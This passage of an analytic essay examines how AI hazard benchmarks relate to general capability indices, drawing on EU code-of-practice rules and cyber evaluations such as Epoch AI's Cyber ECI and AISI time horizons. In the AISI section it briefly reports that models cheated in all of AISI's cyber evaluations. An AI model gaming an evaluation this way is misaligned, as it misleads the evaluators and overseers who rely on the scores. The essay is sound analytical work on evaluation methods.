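How a benchmark turns answers into a score can also affect the result. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the adjusted correlation between R-Judge and avoidance of blackmail and leaks was +0.41 when R-Judge was scored by the share of harmless sessions recognised, and −0.46 when it was scored by the share of unsafe sessions recognised. Both correlations come from the same 18 models, and neither was statistically significant.

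### A control that contains the hazard

General indices often include tests close to the hazard, such as MMLU's questions on virology and computer security, or the ECI's software benchmarks, which draw on the same skills as hacking. Subtracting such an index removes part of the hazard-specific signal along with general capability.

Adjusting cyber hazard scores for a general capability index also removes some cyber-specific signal if the index includes cyber tests. Suppose models have a general ability and an unrelated cyber ability, each with variance 1, and a cyber hazard test measures the sum of the two. Ignoring measurement error, adjusting for a purely general index would leave a residual equal to the cyber ability. If one in ten of the index's benchmarks were also cyber tests, the residual's variance would be 20% lower. It would be 38% lower with two in ten and 80% lower with five in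 ten.

The residual would also be biased against strong models. When two of ten tests are cyber tests, the residual equals 0.77 times the cyber ability minus 0.15 times the general ability. If two models had the same cyber ability, the one with more general ability would appear to have less hazard-specific skill.

An evaluator can leave benchmarks that overlap with the hazard out of the general capability index, but must decide which ones to exclude. For a cyber hazard score, removing security questions makes the index a fairer control. If the evaluator also removes every programming test, ordinary programming ability moves into the residual, and a model that is merely good at writing software looks like a specialist in attacking it. Whether to treat programming as general capability or as part of the hazard depends on what the evaluator wants the residual to measure, so statistics can't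 settle it.

These scores also cannot show what would happen if a developer improved one ability alone. Only an intervention such as unlearning can show that, because the same observational data fit several causal explanations (*Why controlling for a variable doesn't usually work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum).

### What else may be left over

Even with a reliable index, the right scale and no overlap, the residual contains everything that affects the hazard score but not the index, such as refusals. If the model with the 75% hazard score refused a fifth of the questions and the evaluator marked the refusals as wrong, its score would fall to 60% and its residual from +4.7 to −10.3.

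How often models refuse or give other unusable answers may also depend on general capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the share of valid outputs on InjecAgent ranged from 39% to 100% and had a correlation of 0.55 with capability. The smallest Llama model gave valid outputs for only 116 of 300 items. It resisted 32% of the attacks in those items, but its score could range from 12% to 74% depending on how the evaluator counts the invalid outputs. Any residual calculated from that score would mostly reflect the counting rule.

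After removing capability, the audit also found large differences between developers. Among three models with similar capability, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.99 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. Differences in safety training are a likely cause, although the audit can't establish that, and its measure of capability leaves out skill with tools. On a hazard test that a model can refuse, part of the residual would probably also reflect safety training.

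Prompts and software also affect the results. The audit's researchers first used developers' reported MMLU scores, which came from tests under differing conditions, and MMLU had a weight of 0.42 on the first principal component. When they ran MMLU themselves, with the same questions and procedure for every model, the weight rose to 0.74. If a developer spends weeks finding the best prompts for a biology hazard test but takes its general scores from a standard run, the extra effort will show up as a positive residual.

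A badly designed score can also produce a misleadingly high residual. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe sessions that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.690, which is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 4% of the harmless sessions, yet its published accuracy figures imply an F1 of about 0.7. o3-mini recognised 97% of them and scored nearly the same, 0.702. Because Llama 3.1 8B has a low general capability score, its residual would be high, and it would appear unusually good at spotting danger for its general capability.

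A high residual can come from training on the test or from real hazardous knowledge. An evaluator can check for training on the test by giving the model new questions on the same subject. The residual should be much smaller on the new questions if the model has memorised the public test, and should stay high if the knowledge is real. The comparison works only if the residual is reliable enough. At a reliability of 0.47, a model with a high residual on one set of questions would often have an ordinary one on the next by chance.

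## Whether hazard benchmarks predict more than a general index does

A residual score can be reliable without being useful. If a model scores five points higher on a biology benchmark than its general capability predicts, an evaluator needs to know whether it is also more helpful in real laboratory work than its general capability predicts. This is a question of incremental validity, which is whether a test improves the prediction of an outcome beyond what other available information allows. Sechrest recommended it as a criterion for psychological tests in 1963.

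### Two regressions on the same models

The evaluator needs a general index, a hazard score and an outcome for each model in a panel, and fits two equations:

outcome = a + b × general index

outcome = a′ + b′ × general index + c × hazard score

The first equation is the second with c set to zero, so statisticians call the two nested. The comparison uses R², the share of the variation in the outcome that an equation accounts for. With r standing for the correlations between outcome O, general index G and hazard score H, the second equation raises R² by:

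(r_OH − r_OG × r_GH)² / (1 − r_GH²)

Suppose the outcome is success in realistic biology tasks, and the general index correlates with it at 0.80, so the index accounts for 64% of the variation (R²). The hazard test correlates with the index at 0.86. If the hazard test also correlates with the outcome at 0.80, adding it raises R² to 69%. If it correlates with the outcome at 0.69, it adds nothing, even though it would account for 47% of the variation on its own. A hazard benchmark can therefore predict real performance quite well and still have no incremental validity over the index.

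An extra predictor never lowers R² on the models used to fit the equation. In a panel of 20 models, a column of random numbers would raise the 64% by about two points on average. Evaluators avoid this by scoring both equations on held-out models. They divide the panel into five groups, fit the equations on four, predict the outcomes in the fifth, and repeat until every group has been held out once. On held-out models, a useless predictor tends to make the predictions slightly worse. Closely related models should stay in the same group, because otherwise the equations will be fitted on near-copies of the models whose outcomes they predict.

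Testing on held-out models doesn't remove the problem Westfall and Yarkoni describe, in which two noisy measures of the same trait both help predict an outcome. Suppose the outcome correlates at 0.9 with true general capability, and the index and the hazard test both measure only general capability, each with a reliability of 0.90. The index alone gives an R² of 73%, and adding the hazard test raises it to 77%. The prediction improves even though the hazard test contains no hazard-specific signal. The evaluator can check for this by replacing the hazard test with another general benchmark of similar reliability. If the hazard test measures only general capability, the replacement should improve the prediction just as much.

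### When structure and prediction disagree

Zhu ran a related test on the 96 model configurations whose scores he also adjusted for release date. He studied economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, so the results bear on hazard benchmarks only by analogy. Four of his 12 benchmarks were economic: GDPval, which compares pairs of models' answers to professional tasks; Terminal-Bench v2.1, which tests models on command-line tasks; and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, in which a model uses tools to serve a simulated customer. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

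Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis. The second had two parts:

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One factor dominates | More than 50% of the variation that three factors capture | 74.5% | Passed |
| 2a. That factor follows release date | Date accounts for at least 30% of it, and for less of the other factors | 50.5% | Passed |
| 2b. Adjusting for date shrinks it | Its share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Failed |
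| 3. Economic benchmarks form their own factor | After the date adjustment, parallel analysis keeps a factor on which all four have their main weight | Only a general factor kept | Failed |
| 4. Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | The 95% interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Gain of 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) | Passed |

The third and fourth results seem to conflict. The third comes from a structural test, which looks for groups of benchmarks that vary together. The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variation in all 12 benchmarks, and parallel analysis supported keeping only that component. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks loaded on one, but so did a hard command-line test that he had classed as scientific coding. That factor seems to reflect skill at multi-step work more than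 economic skill.

The fourth is a predictive test. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores on held-out models from the other 11, using either their plain average or three factor scores. He recalculated the factors for each group of held-out models so that those models had no influence on them. For the four economic benchmarks, the average gave an R² of 0.771 and the three factors gave 0.808. The three factors therefore removed about a sixth of the squared error left by the average.

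The size and direction of the gain depended on the statistical method. Two linear methods gave gains of 0.037 and 0.036, but two methods that use decision trees gave losses of 0.23 and 0.18, meaning the single index did better. The tree methods fitted the data worse, and 96 configurations is a small sample for them, so Zhu has good reason to prefer the linear results.

The gain averaged 0.048 on the eight other benchmarks, slightly more than on the four economic ones. When each economic benchmark was predicted, the other three always remained among the predictors, and Zhu acknowledges that withholding all four together would be a sharper test. His result shows that the 12 benchmarks contain more information than one index can hold, but not that the economic benchmarks add anything the others lack. A test of incremental validity would also use a benchmark to predict something else, whereas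 his equations predict the benchmark itself.

### How one factor can dominate and still miss a lot

Zhu's two tests disagree partly because one can detect much smaller effects than the other. With 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, a second component had to explain about 13% of the total variation to beat random data, and it explained about 8%. The predictive test can detect a gain of a few hundredths.

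Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that only one benchmark measures, because it treats whatever is unique to one benchmark as error. If an evaluator added a single virology test to a set of mathematics and coding tests, factor analysis would count any virology-specific signal as error, however strong and repeatable it was. Zhu makes a similar point about his predictive test, which needs related benchmarks in the set. He says that a benchmark for a new ability needs to be checked against an outside outcome instead.

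Even when an index accounts for 77% of the variation in a benchmark, models with the same index value can still score quite differently. The remaining variation has a standard deviation equal to 48% of the original, so two such models will typically differ on the benchmark by 0.68 standard deviations. On the hypothetical hazard test used earlier, with a standard deviation of 12 points, that is a gap of 8 points. Some of the gap would be noise, but it would still be useful to an evaluator choosing which of the two models to examine first.

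### How well the ECI predicts METR's task horizons

Ho and colleagues compared their general capability score with a measure that lies outside it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long people take. Ho and colleagues picked about 60% of the models with horizon data at random, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and kept the other models for validation. The resulting equation is:

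time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

It gives about 15 minutes for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about three hours for GPT-5. They then repeated the exercise with single benchmarks in place of the general score:

| Predictor | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability score | 0.85 | about 26 |
| GPQA | 0.75 | not stated |
| FrontierMath | 0.97 | about 10 |
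| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 | at least 5 each |

Ho and colleagues don't state the number of models behind the 0.85, but their remark that 13 models is around half the number available for the general score implies about 26. Twenty of their 38 benchmarks had too few models in common with METR's data to test. Six of the other 18 predicted horizons better than the general score, but each of those comparisons used 13 models or fewer, and Ho and colleagues warn that high correlations are much easier to get from so few. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench each had a negative R², which means that predicting the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate.

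The general score beat the typical benchmark by a wide margin, but its lead over GPQA is less certain. With 26 models, an R² of 0.85 is compatible with true values from about 0.69 to 0.93, and the range would be wider using only the validation models. Capability and time horizons both rise with release date, so some of the 0.85 comes from that shared trend. A regression on release date alone would be a useful baseline.

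These results set a high standard for hazard benchmarks, because one general number already predicts performance on long tasks well. But Ho and colleagues compared predictors without combining them, so it is still unknown whether adding any single benchmark to the general score would improve the prediction. No one appears to have published the two nested regressions that would test this for a hazard benchmark and a hazardous outcome.

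### Why real attacks can't serve as the outcome

The ideal outcome for a hazard benchmark to predict would be how much harm people did with each model, but nobody can run that regression. If no one has used any of the 50 models in a panel to make a biological weapon, the outcome is zero for all of them and there is no variation to predict. Cyberattacks are common, but investigators seldom know which model helped the attacker, if any did, or how the attack would have gone without it.

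Safeguards would distort the results even if attacks were more frequent. When a model scores high on a hazard benchmark, its developer may restrict access to it or train it to refuse harmful requests. If those measures work, the most dangerous models will be involved in few attacks, and the benchmark will look like a poor predictor because developers acted on the scores. A model's popularity also matters, since a weak model with a hundred million users may be involved in more incidents than a strong one with a thousand.

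Better incident records would help somewhat. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI models commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, including which model was involved. Over several years, these reports could produce usable data on cyber incidents, though hopefully there will be no incidents involving mass-casualty weapons to report.

### Substitute outcomes

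Evaluators need to measure something that resembles the harm they want to predict. General capability affects scores on every available substitute to some degree, which limits how much a hazard benchmark can add to a general index.

Held-out realistic tasks, such as breaking into a practice network that the model has never seen, are the easiest to run on many models, but they depend heavily on general capability. The general score had an R² of 0.85 for METR's horizons, and Zhu's plain average had an R² of 0.77 for the economic benchmarks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found a weaker correlation of 0.60 between general capability and success in simulated customer service (an R² of 0.36), though from only 18 models. If an index explains 85% of the variation in a task and measurement error accounts for another 5%, even a perfect hazard benchmark can explain at most another 10 percentage points.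 Realistic tasks may also share software or authors with the benchmark, which would inflate their correlation.

Trials of human assistance, such as the randomised laboratory trial described with the biology benchmarks, come closer to the harm that evaluators fear. They measure how much better participants with a model do than participants without one. The benefit probably depends heavily on the model's general skill at explaining and correcting mistakes, but also on the participants' own skill, their patience with the model and the model's refusals. General capability may therefore predict this outcome less well than it predicts performance on tasks the model does alone.

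The obstacle is sample size. If 10% of novices succeed without a model and 20% with one, a trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing ten models would take about 2,000 participants plus a control group, and the regression would still have only ten data points. Trials can show that a particular model is dangerous, but they need too many participants to show whether a benchmark predicts danger across models.

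Expert ratings, in which specialists read a model's answers and judge how far they would help someone with harmful intentions, cost less. However, general capability can influence the ratings, since a clear and confident answer may seem more useful than it is. An expert's overall impression of a model could also affect every rating, like the classmates' impressions in Campbell and Fiske's school study. Such judgements may closely follow other tests. GDPval scores models by direct comparison of their answers, and three factors from the other 11 benchmarks predicted its scores with an R² of 0.88. Experts can reduce the problem by rating answers without knowing which model wrote them, and by checking whether specific steps are correct instead of giving an overall grade.

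These outcome measures aren't necessarily flawed if they depend heavily on general capability. If generally capable models would help attackers most, a good outcome measure should reflect that, and a hazard benchmark's lack of incremental validity would not be evidence that the hazard isn't real.

### Where policy lets general measures stand in

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of general capability, as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. In practice, training compute is the first indicator. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives thresholds of 10^23 operations for a general-purpose model and 10^25 for one with systemic risk, which brings the strictest duties for developers. A model above the higher threshold falls under those duties by default,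 even if no one has run a hazard test on it.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of such models can comply with the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code is voluntary and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter lets developers use training compute, among other things, to decide when to run quick evaluations during development.

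It also gives lighter treatment to a "similarly safe or safer" model, which a developer compares with a "safe reference model". The new model must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It never beats the reference model on a relevant quick benchmark by more than a negligible margin of error.
- The developer knows of no difference in features such as design, capabilities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

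Published versions of the second condition differ. The PDF of 10 July 2025 requires only that the benchmarks be "relevant", while another version requires them to measure both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. The stricter wording would rule out relying on a general index alone, and even the looser wording makes it hard to justify leaving out hazard tests.

The status mainly exempts the developer from independent external evaluation and some publication duties. The developer still has to assess the risks itself, so the comparison doesn't replace all hazard testing. The security rules rely more on general capability. A developer does not have to apply the code's protections against theft to a model less capable than one anyone can download.

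The reference model can be one of the developer's own earlier releases. It must either have completed the code's full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. A model that qualifies by its release date may never have gone through the code's process, but the developer must know it well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

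How strict the benchmark condition is in practice depends on the margin of error. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as the reference model, and the developer compares them on ten benchmarks with independent errors. With no margin, the new model would score no higher than the reference model on all ten about 0.1% of the time. With a margin of two standard errors, it would pass 79% of the time, but a model that is truly one standard error better on every benchmark would also pass 18% of the time. Samwald and colleagues also ask for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover uncertainty, which would make the condition harder to meet.

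Industry uses the same kind of comparison. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, calls it a relative capability assessment. In its example, a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe enough to release, so the comparison uses hazard tests.

Developers' safety policies also focus on specific hazards. When METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* first surveyed them in August 2024, every policy it covered set thresholds for particular capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and required stronger safeguards as models approached them. METR's template policy for developers behind the frontier does include a general capability threshold, such as the level of the best models of early 2024. However, a model below that threshold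 counts as safe only if it also scores substantially lower than those models and human experts on hazard benchmarks that are cheap to run.

### The case for the shortcut and the case against it

General measures are cheap, and a developer can estimate training compute before training begins. They also avoid the refusals that now make some hazard tests less reliable, since models seldom refuse mathematics questions. In the 2024 data from Ren and colleagues, training compute predicted how open models ranked on WMDP biology about as well as the capability score did. A general measure may also give some warning of hazards that have no benchmark yet, if those hazards grow with capability too.

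The shortcut saves more testing when the correlation is stronger. In the hypothetical panel used earlier, the average hazard score is 60% and the average index is 140. Suppose a model needs strong safeguards if it scores 70% or more on the hazard test. With a correlation of 0.86, a model with an index of 140 has about a 5% chance of reaching 70%. An evaluator who accepts that risk can skip the hazard test for every model below 140, or half the panel. If the correlation were 0.50, the same 5% risk would require testing every model above 133, or almost nine in ten. Correlations tend to be weaker among models of one generation, so a general index may save very little testing there.

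The main objection to relying on a general index is that it can miss specialised capabilities. A developer can train a model on virology papers or attack code and barely change its score on the index, as the unlearning results from Zephyr-7B suggest. Results in a whole field can also move ahead of the general trend, as they have in cyber. The third condition in the code of practice covers such differences, but only if the developer knows about them and recognises the risk.

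Compute thresholds also go out of date. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If that continued, a model trained in two years with about 3 × 10^23 operations, far below the EU's higher threshold, would be as capable as one trained today with 10^25. Their estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold one. A threshold set on a capability index would avoid this problem.

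The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, proposes a "dual-trigger framework" that combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks. This seems the better approach. If a general measure triggers an unnecessary hazard test, the developer loses some time and money, but if it exempts a specialised model from the test, nobody may discover the hazard until someone uses it.

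## Cyber benchmarks

Cybersecurity is the only hazard for which Epoch AI publishes an index alongside its general one. This index, the Cyber ECI, uses the same scale as the general index, so readers can subtract one from the other. In June 2026, Epoch AI used the Cyber ECI to argue that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was far ahead of the cyber trend. That lead was specific to cyber only if the model was not equally far ahead in other areas.

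### How Epoch AI builds the index

Epoch AI's mathematics and software indices reuse benchmarks from its general index, the ECI. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that this doesn't work for cyber because the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI therefore adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the general set and refits the ECI's S-shaped curves to all the benchmarks together, which it calls a joint fit.

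Epoch AI then keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes but re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. A model's Cyber ECI is the capability that best accounts for those scores, given how well other models scored on the same benchmarks. Only models with scores on at least two cyber benchmarks get a Cyber ECI. Epoch AI computes a 90% interval by repeating the estimate 2,000 times on resampled data.

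The 34 benchmarks probably come from only 15 test suites, the ones listed in Epoch AI's June analysis, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Counting every part of those suites separately gives exactly 34. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) contributes four tiers of capture-the-flag tasks and two "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. OpenAI contributes two versions of a capture-the-flag set and 15 ranges of its own, which probably count as 15 separate benchmarks. Epoch AI takes the scores on these ranges from OpenAI's own reports, so they affect the Cyber ECI of OpenAI's models far more than that of Anthropic's.

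The suites also use different scoring rules. Cybench reports a model's average success on a single attempt, whereas OpenAI counts a range as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts on average would pass such a range about 81% of the time. Because each benchmark has its own curve, the difference in rules does little harm as long as every model on a given benchmark is scored by the same rule.

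The scaling limits what the index can show. In this invented example, three models take a mathematics benchmark and a cyber benchmark:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mathematics benchmark | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Cyber benchmark | 12% | 50% | 88% |

In log-odds, the cyber scores rise twice as fast as the mathematics scores. The joint fit accounts for this by giving the cyber benchmark a slope of 2 and the mathematics benchmark a slope of 1. When Epoch AI re-estimates the three models' capabilities from the cyber scores, it gets 0, 1 and 2, the same as their general capabilities, so the estimates no longer show the faster progress in cyber. A fourth model with a general capability of 1.5 should score 73% on the cyber benchmark. If it scores 88%, its cyber capability is estimated at 2, half a unit above its general capability.

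The index can therefore reveal a one-off jump, or a family of models that moves from behind to ahead. It can't show whether cyber skills have improved faster than others over several years, and Epoch AI warns against using it for that. It may also understate a jump when only a few recent models have taken a new benchmark, because the outlier itself helps to determine the curve and so looks less unusual.

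### Seven months ahead of the cyber trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to partner organisations, for defensive work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared the same month. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to Cyber ECI values since early 2025 and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5), so the two intervals overlap.

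Epoch AI found two reasons why some commentators had judged Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal. Several early tests used an internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview that performed close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. The first comparisons also relied on benchmarks such as Cybench and CyberGym, where Mythos Preview already scored near the maximum.

Most of the lead comes from four suites on which scores were not yet near the maximum: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges, and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, which uses flawed financial contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Setting that maximum takes some judgement. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its 898 software flaws allow the outcome the test requires, so Epoch AI counted 65% as a perfect score. Epoch AI reports that its results hold for any ceiling of 50% or more.

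These suites mostly test exploit development, turning a known flaw into a working attack. The case is much weaker for vulnerability discovery, which means finding the flaw. All existing benchmarks of discovery in source code are saturated, so Epoch AI counted publicly recorded flaws at 21 organisations. The number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May.

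That increase could come from spending as much as from skill, because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model. An earlier model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, heavily audited networking software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

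A hazard-specific gain, if there was one, is therefore narrower than the word "cyber" suggests.

### How far ahead the model was in general

Epoch AI's June analysis compares Mythos Preview only with the cyber trend. The early checkpoint has no general ECI, which requires scores on at least four general benchmarks. The best available figure for general capability comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model's abilities in software engineering, reasoning, computer use, office work and research are well beyond those of any earlier Claude model, and that its overall gains are above the previous trend. Anthropic tracks that trend with an internal version of the ECI, whose values differ from the public ones. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 later that month, Anthropic reported that its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6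 points a year on this index, and that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above their trend line. At that rate, 5.8 points is about five months of progress.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead in cyber and about five months ahead in general capability. Even if the general figure were exact, the cyber interval of 3 to 13 months would leave a cyber-specific lead of anywhere from −2 to +8 months. General capability may account for most of the cyber lead, and the data are compatible with it accounting for all of it.

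The comparison is also rough because Anthropic's line covers only its own models, Epoch AI's covers models from several developers, and the two indices use different benchmarks. A proper test would subtract a general ECI from a Cyber ECI for the same model version.

Writing an exploit is a kind of programming, and Claude models tend to be stronger in software than in general. Even if Mythos Preview's cyber score is higher than its general capability predicts, its programming skill may explain the difference. Comparing the Cyber ECI with the software index would be a stricter check than comparing it with the general index.

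### Models with the same general capability

Two models with equal general capability but different cyber scores would be better evidence than two trend lines, provided the gap reflects a difference in skill. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are a misleading pair. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they are one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, so a low cyber score could reflect those safeguards instead of its skill.

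Comparing the two versions of Mythos Preview could be more informative because they are stages of one model, and the April version did much better on cyber tests. If general scores barely changed between the two versions, the later training must have improved cyber capability in particular. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this without a general score for the early checkpoint.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the newest case. Irregular, a security company that tested it with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of the 226 tasks (38%) in the FrontierCyber suite. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (15%).

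The evidence on Astra's general capability is mixed. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that goes through OpenAI's published tables, the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but came only fourth on a general index from Artificial Analysis. Astra's gains could be specific to cyber, or the index may simply measure skills other than the ones Astra gained.

The same post reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The drop may mean that Astra had learned about those flaws in training, though the rebuilt tasks may also just be harder. Either way, a model's score on old flaws is a poor guide to how it would handle new ones. In June, Epoch AI had counted ExploitBench among the benchmarks that still had room for higher scores.

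### Cyber and software time horizons

AISI measures cyber progress with time horizons rather than a capability index. It estimates them as METR does, at an 80% success rate, on a "narrow" suite of cyber tasks. Experts have timed themselves on just over a third of the tasks, and AISI uses estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 16 minutes.

In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a doubling time of roughly eight months for cyber tasks, as an upper bound. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in spring 2026, reports a revised estimate of 4.7 months, made in February. It also compares cyber with general software work, using METR's own horizons:

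| Series | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Cyber since late 2024, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Software since late 2024, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Software since late 2024, with Mythos Preview | 4.0 months | 8 times |

Part of the fall in the cyber doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months may come from the choice of starting point rather than a sudden acceleration. The December report's data begin in early 2023, while the 4.7-month estimate begins in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Over that later period, software horizons doubled slightly faster than cyber horizons. When AISI left out one model at a time, its cyber estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which includes the software figure. These data therefore give no evidence that cyber horizons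 were growing faster than software horizons in general up to February 2026.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat AISI's cyber trend by a wide margin. On METR's software tasks, adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. That change implies the model was about two months ahead of the software trend, assuming five to twelve earlier models spread evenly over the period, though rounding in the published figures allows anything from one to three months. By this measure, Mythos Preview's lead was larger in cyber than in software, which is the best sign of a cyber-specific gain in the public data. But this estimate of the software lead is too low if METR's tasks were too easy to show the model's full ability.

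AISI's own tasks were certainly too easy to measure the full ability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI can therefore say that both models beat the trend but not by how much, and it doesn't yet know whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

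AISI's method also holds back the newest models by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Without a limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. In its ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million and finds that recent models benefit most from the extra tokens. A later post on AISI's blog reports that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. Another reports that models cheated in all of AISI's cyber evaluations. If evaluators miss cheating, a model that gets better at finding loopholes in the test will appear to get better at cyberattack.

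### The lag of open-weight models

The best open-weight models have always trailed the best closed models. If cyber skill follows general capability, they should trail by the same amount on cyber benchmarks as on general ones. A longer lag in cyber would suggest that closed developers are doing something that specifically improves cyber skill.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber. Both ends of that estimate come mainly from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June. On narrow tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, but on cyber ranges it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September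 2025.

The closest comparable figure for general capability is a lag of 4 to 8 months, which the *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave at the end of 2025 using outside data. Open-weight models therefore lagged about two months more in cyber than in general capability in 2025. That difference is probably too small to mean much, because the two figures come from different kinds of test. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public benchmarks, which would make the general lag look shorter than it is. Developers can't tune in the same way for AISI's most sensitive cyber tasks, because AISI keeps the details secret. By mid-2026 the cyber lag had shrunk to about the 2025 general lag, but without a general figure for mid-2026 it isn't clear whether the difference has closed. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its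 cyber results.

The longer lag on the ranges is also ambiguous. A range requires a model to carry out a plan with many steps, and when a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether the model lacks the cyber skill for the next step or the general ability to keep going.

The gap between closed and open-weight models widened between the spring and July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 together. CAISI (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on average in one simulated corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most severe outcome, in which an attacker can run any code they like, while the leading US models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. CAISI turned off the US models' safeguards,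 so the difference in scores reflects skill more than refusals.

Like Epoch AI, CAISI combines cyber benchmarks into an overall score. Kimi K3's score comes from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than other models' scores and reflects exploit development more than general cyber skill. The comparison doesn't include a general capability score, so the gap could reflect a difference in general capability.

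The Decoder links the gap to allegations of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's technology. The cyber results can't confirm or rule out the allegation. If it is true, it could explain a cyber lag without any difference in cyber training, because a model trained on another's everyday answers may pick up its general knowledge but not its skill at long, restricted tasks.

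### A by-product of coding, or a trained skill

Many people who build and test these models see cyber skill as a by-product of general progress. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks and that its skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model does well in every area but is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, call its exploit development a step-change over earlier models in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*.

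AISI likewise treats software engineering as a skill set related to cyber but broader. Finding a flaw requires careful reading of code, making an exploit work requires patient debugging, and attacking a network requires sticking to a plan through many failures. Developers train models in all three skills for ordinary customers.

The claim that Anthropic did no security training would be stronger evidence than any correlation, since it is about what the developer changed. But it doesn't rule out all training on security material, because the web text in a model's training data includes security research, and training a model to repair software will include some repairs of security flaws. The claim also comes from the developer and is reported secondhand.

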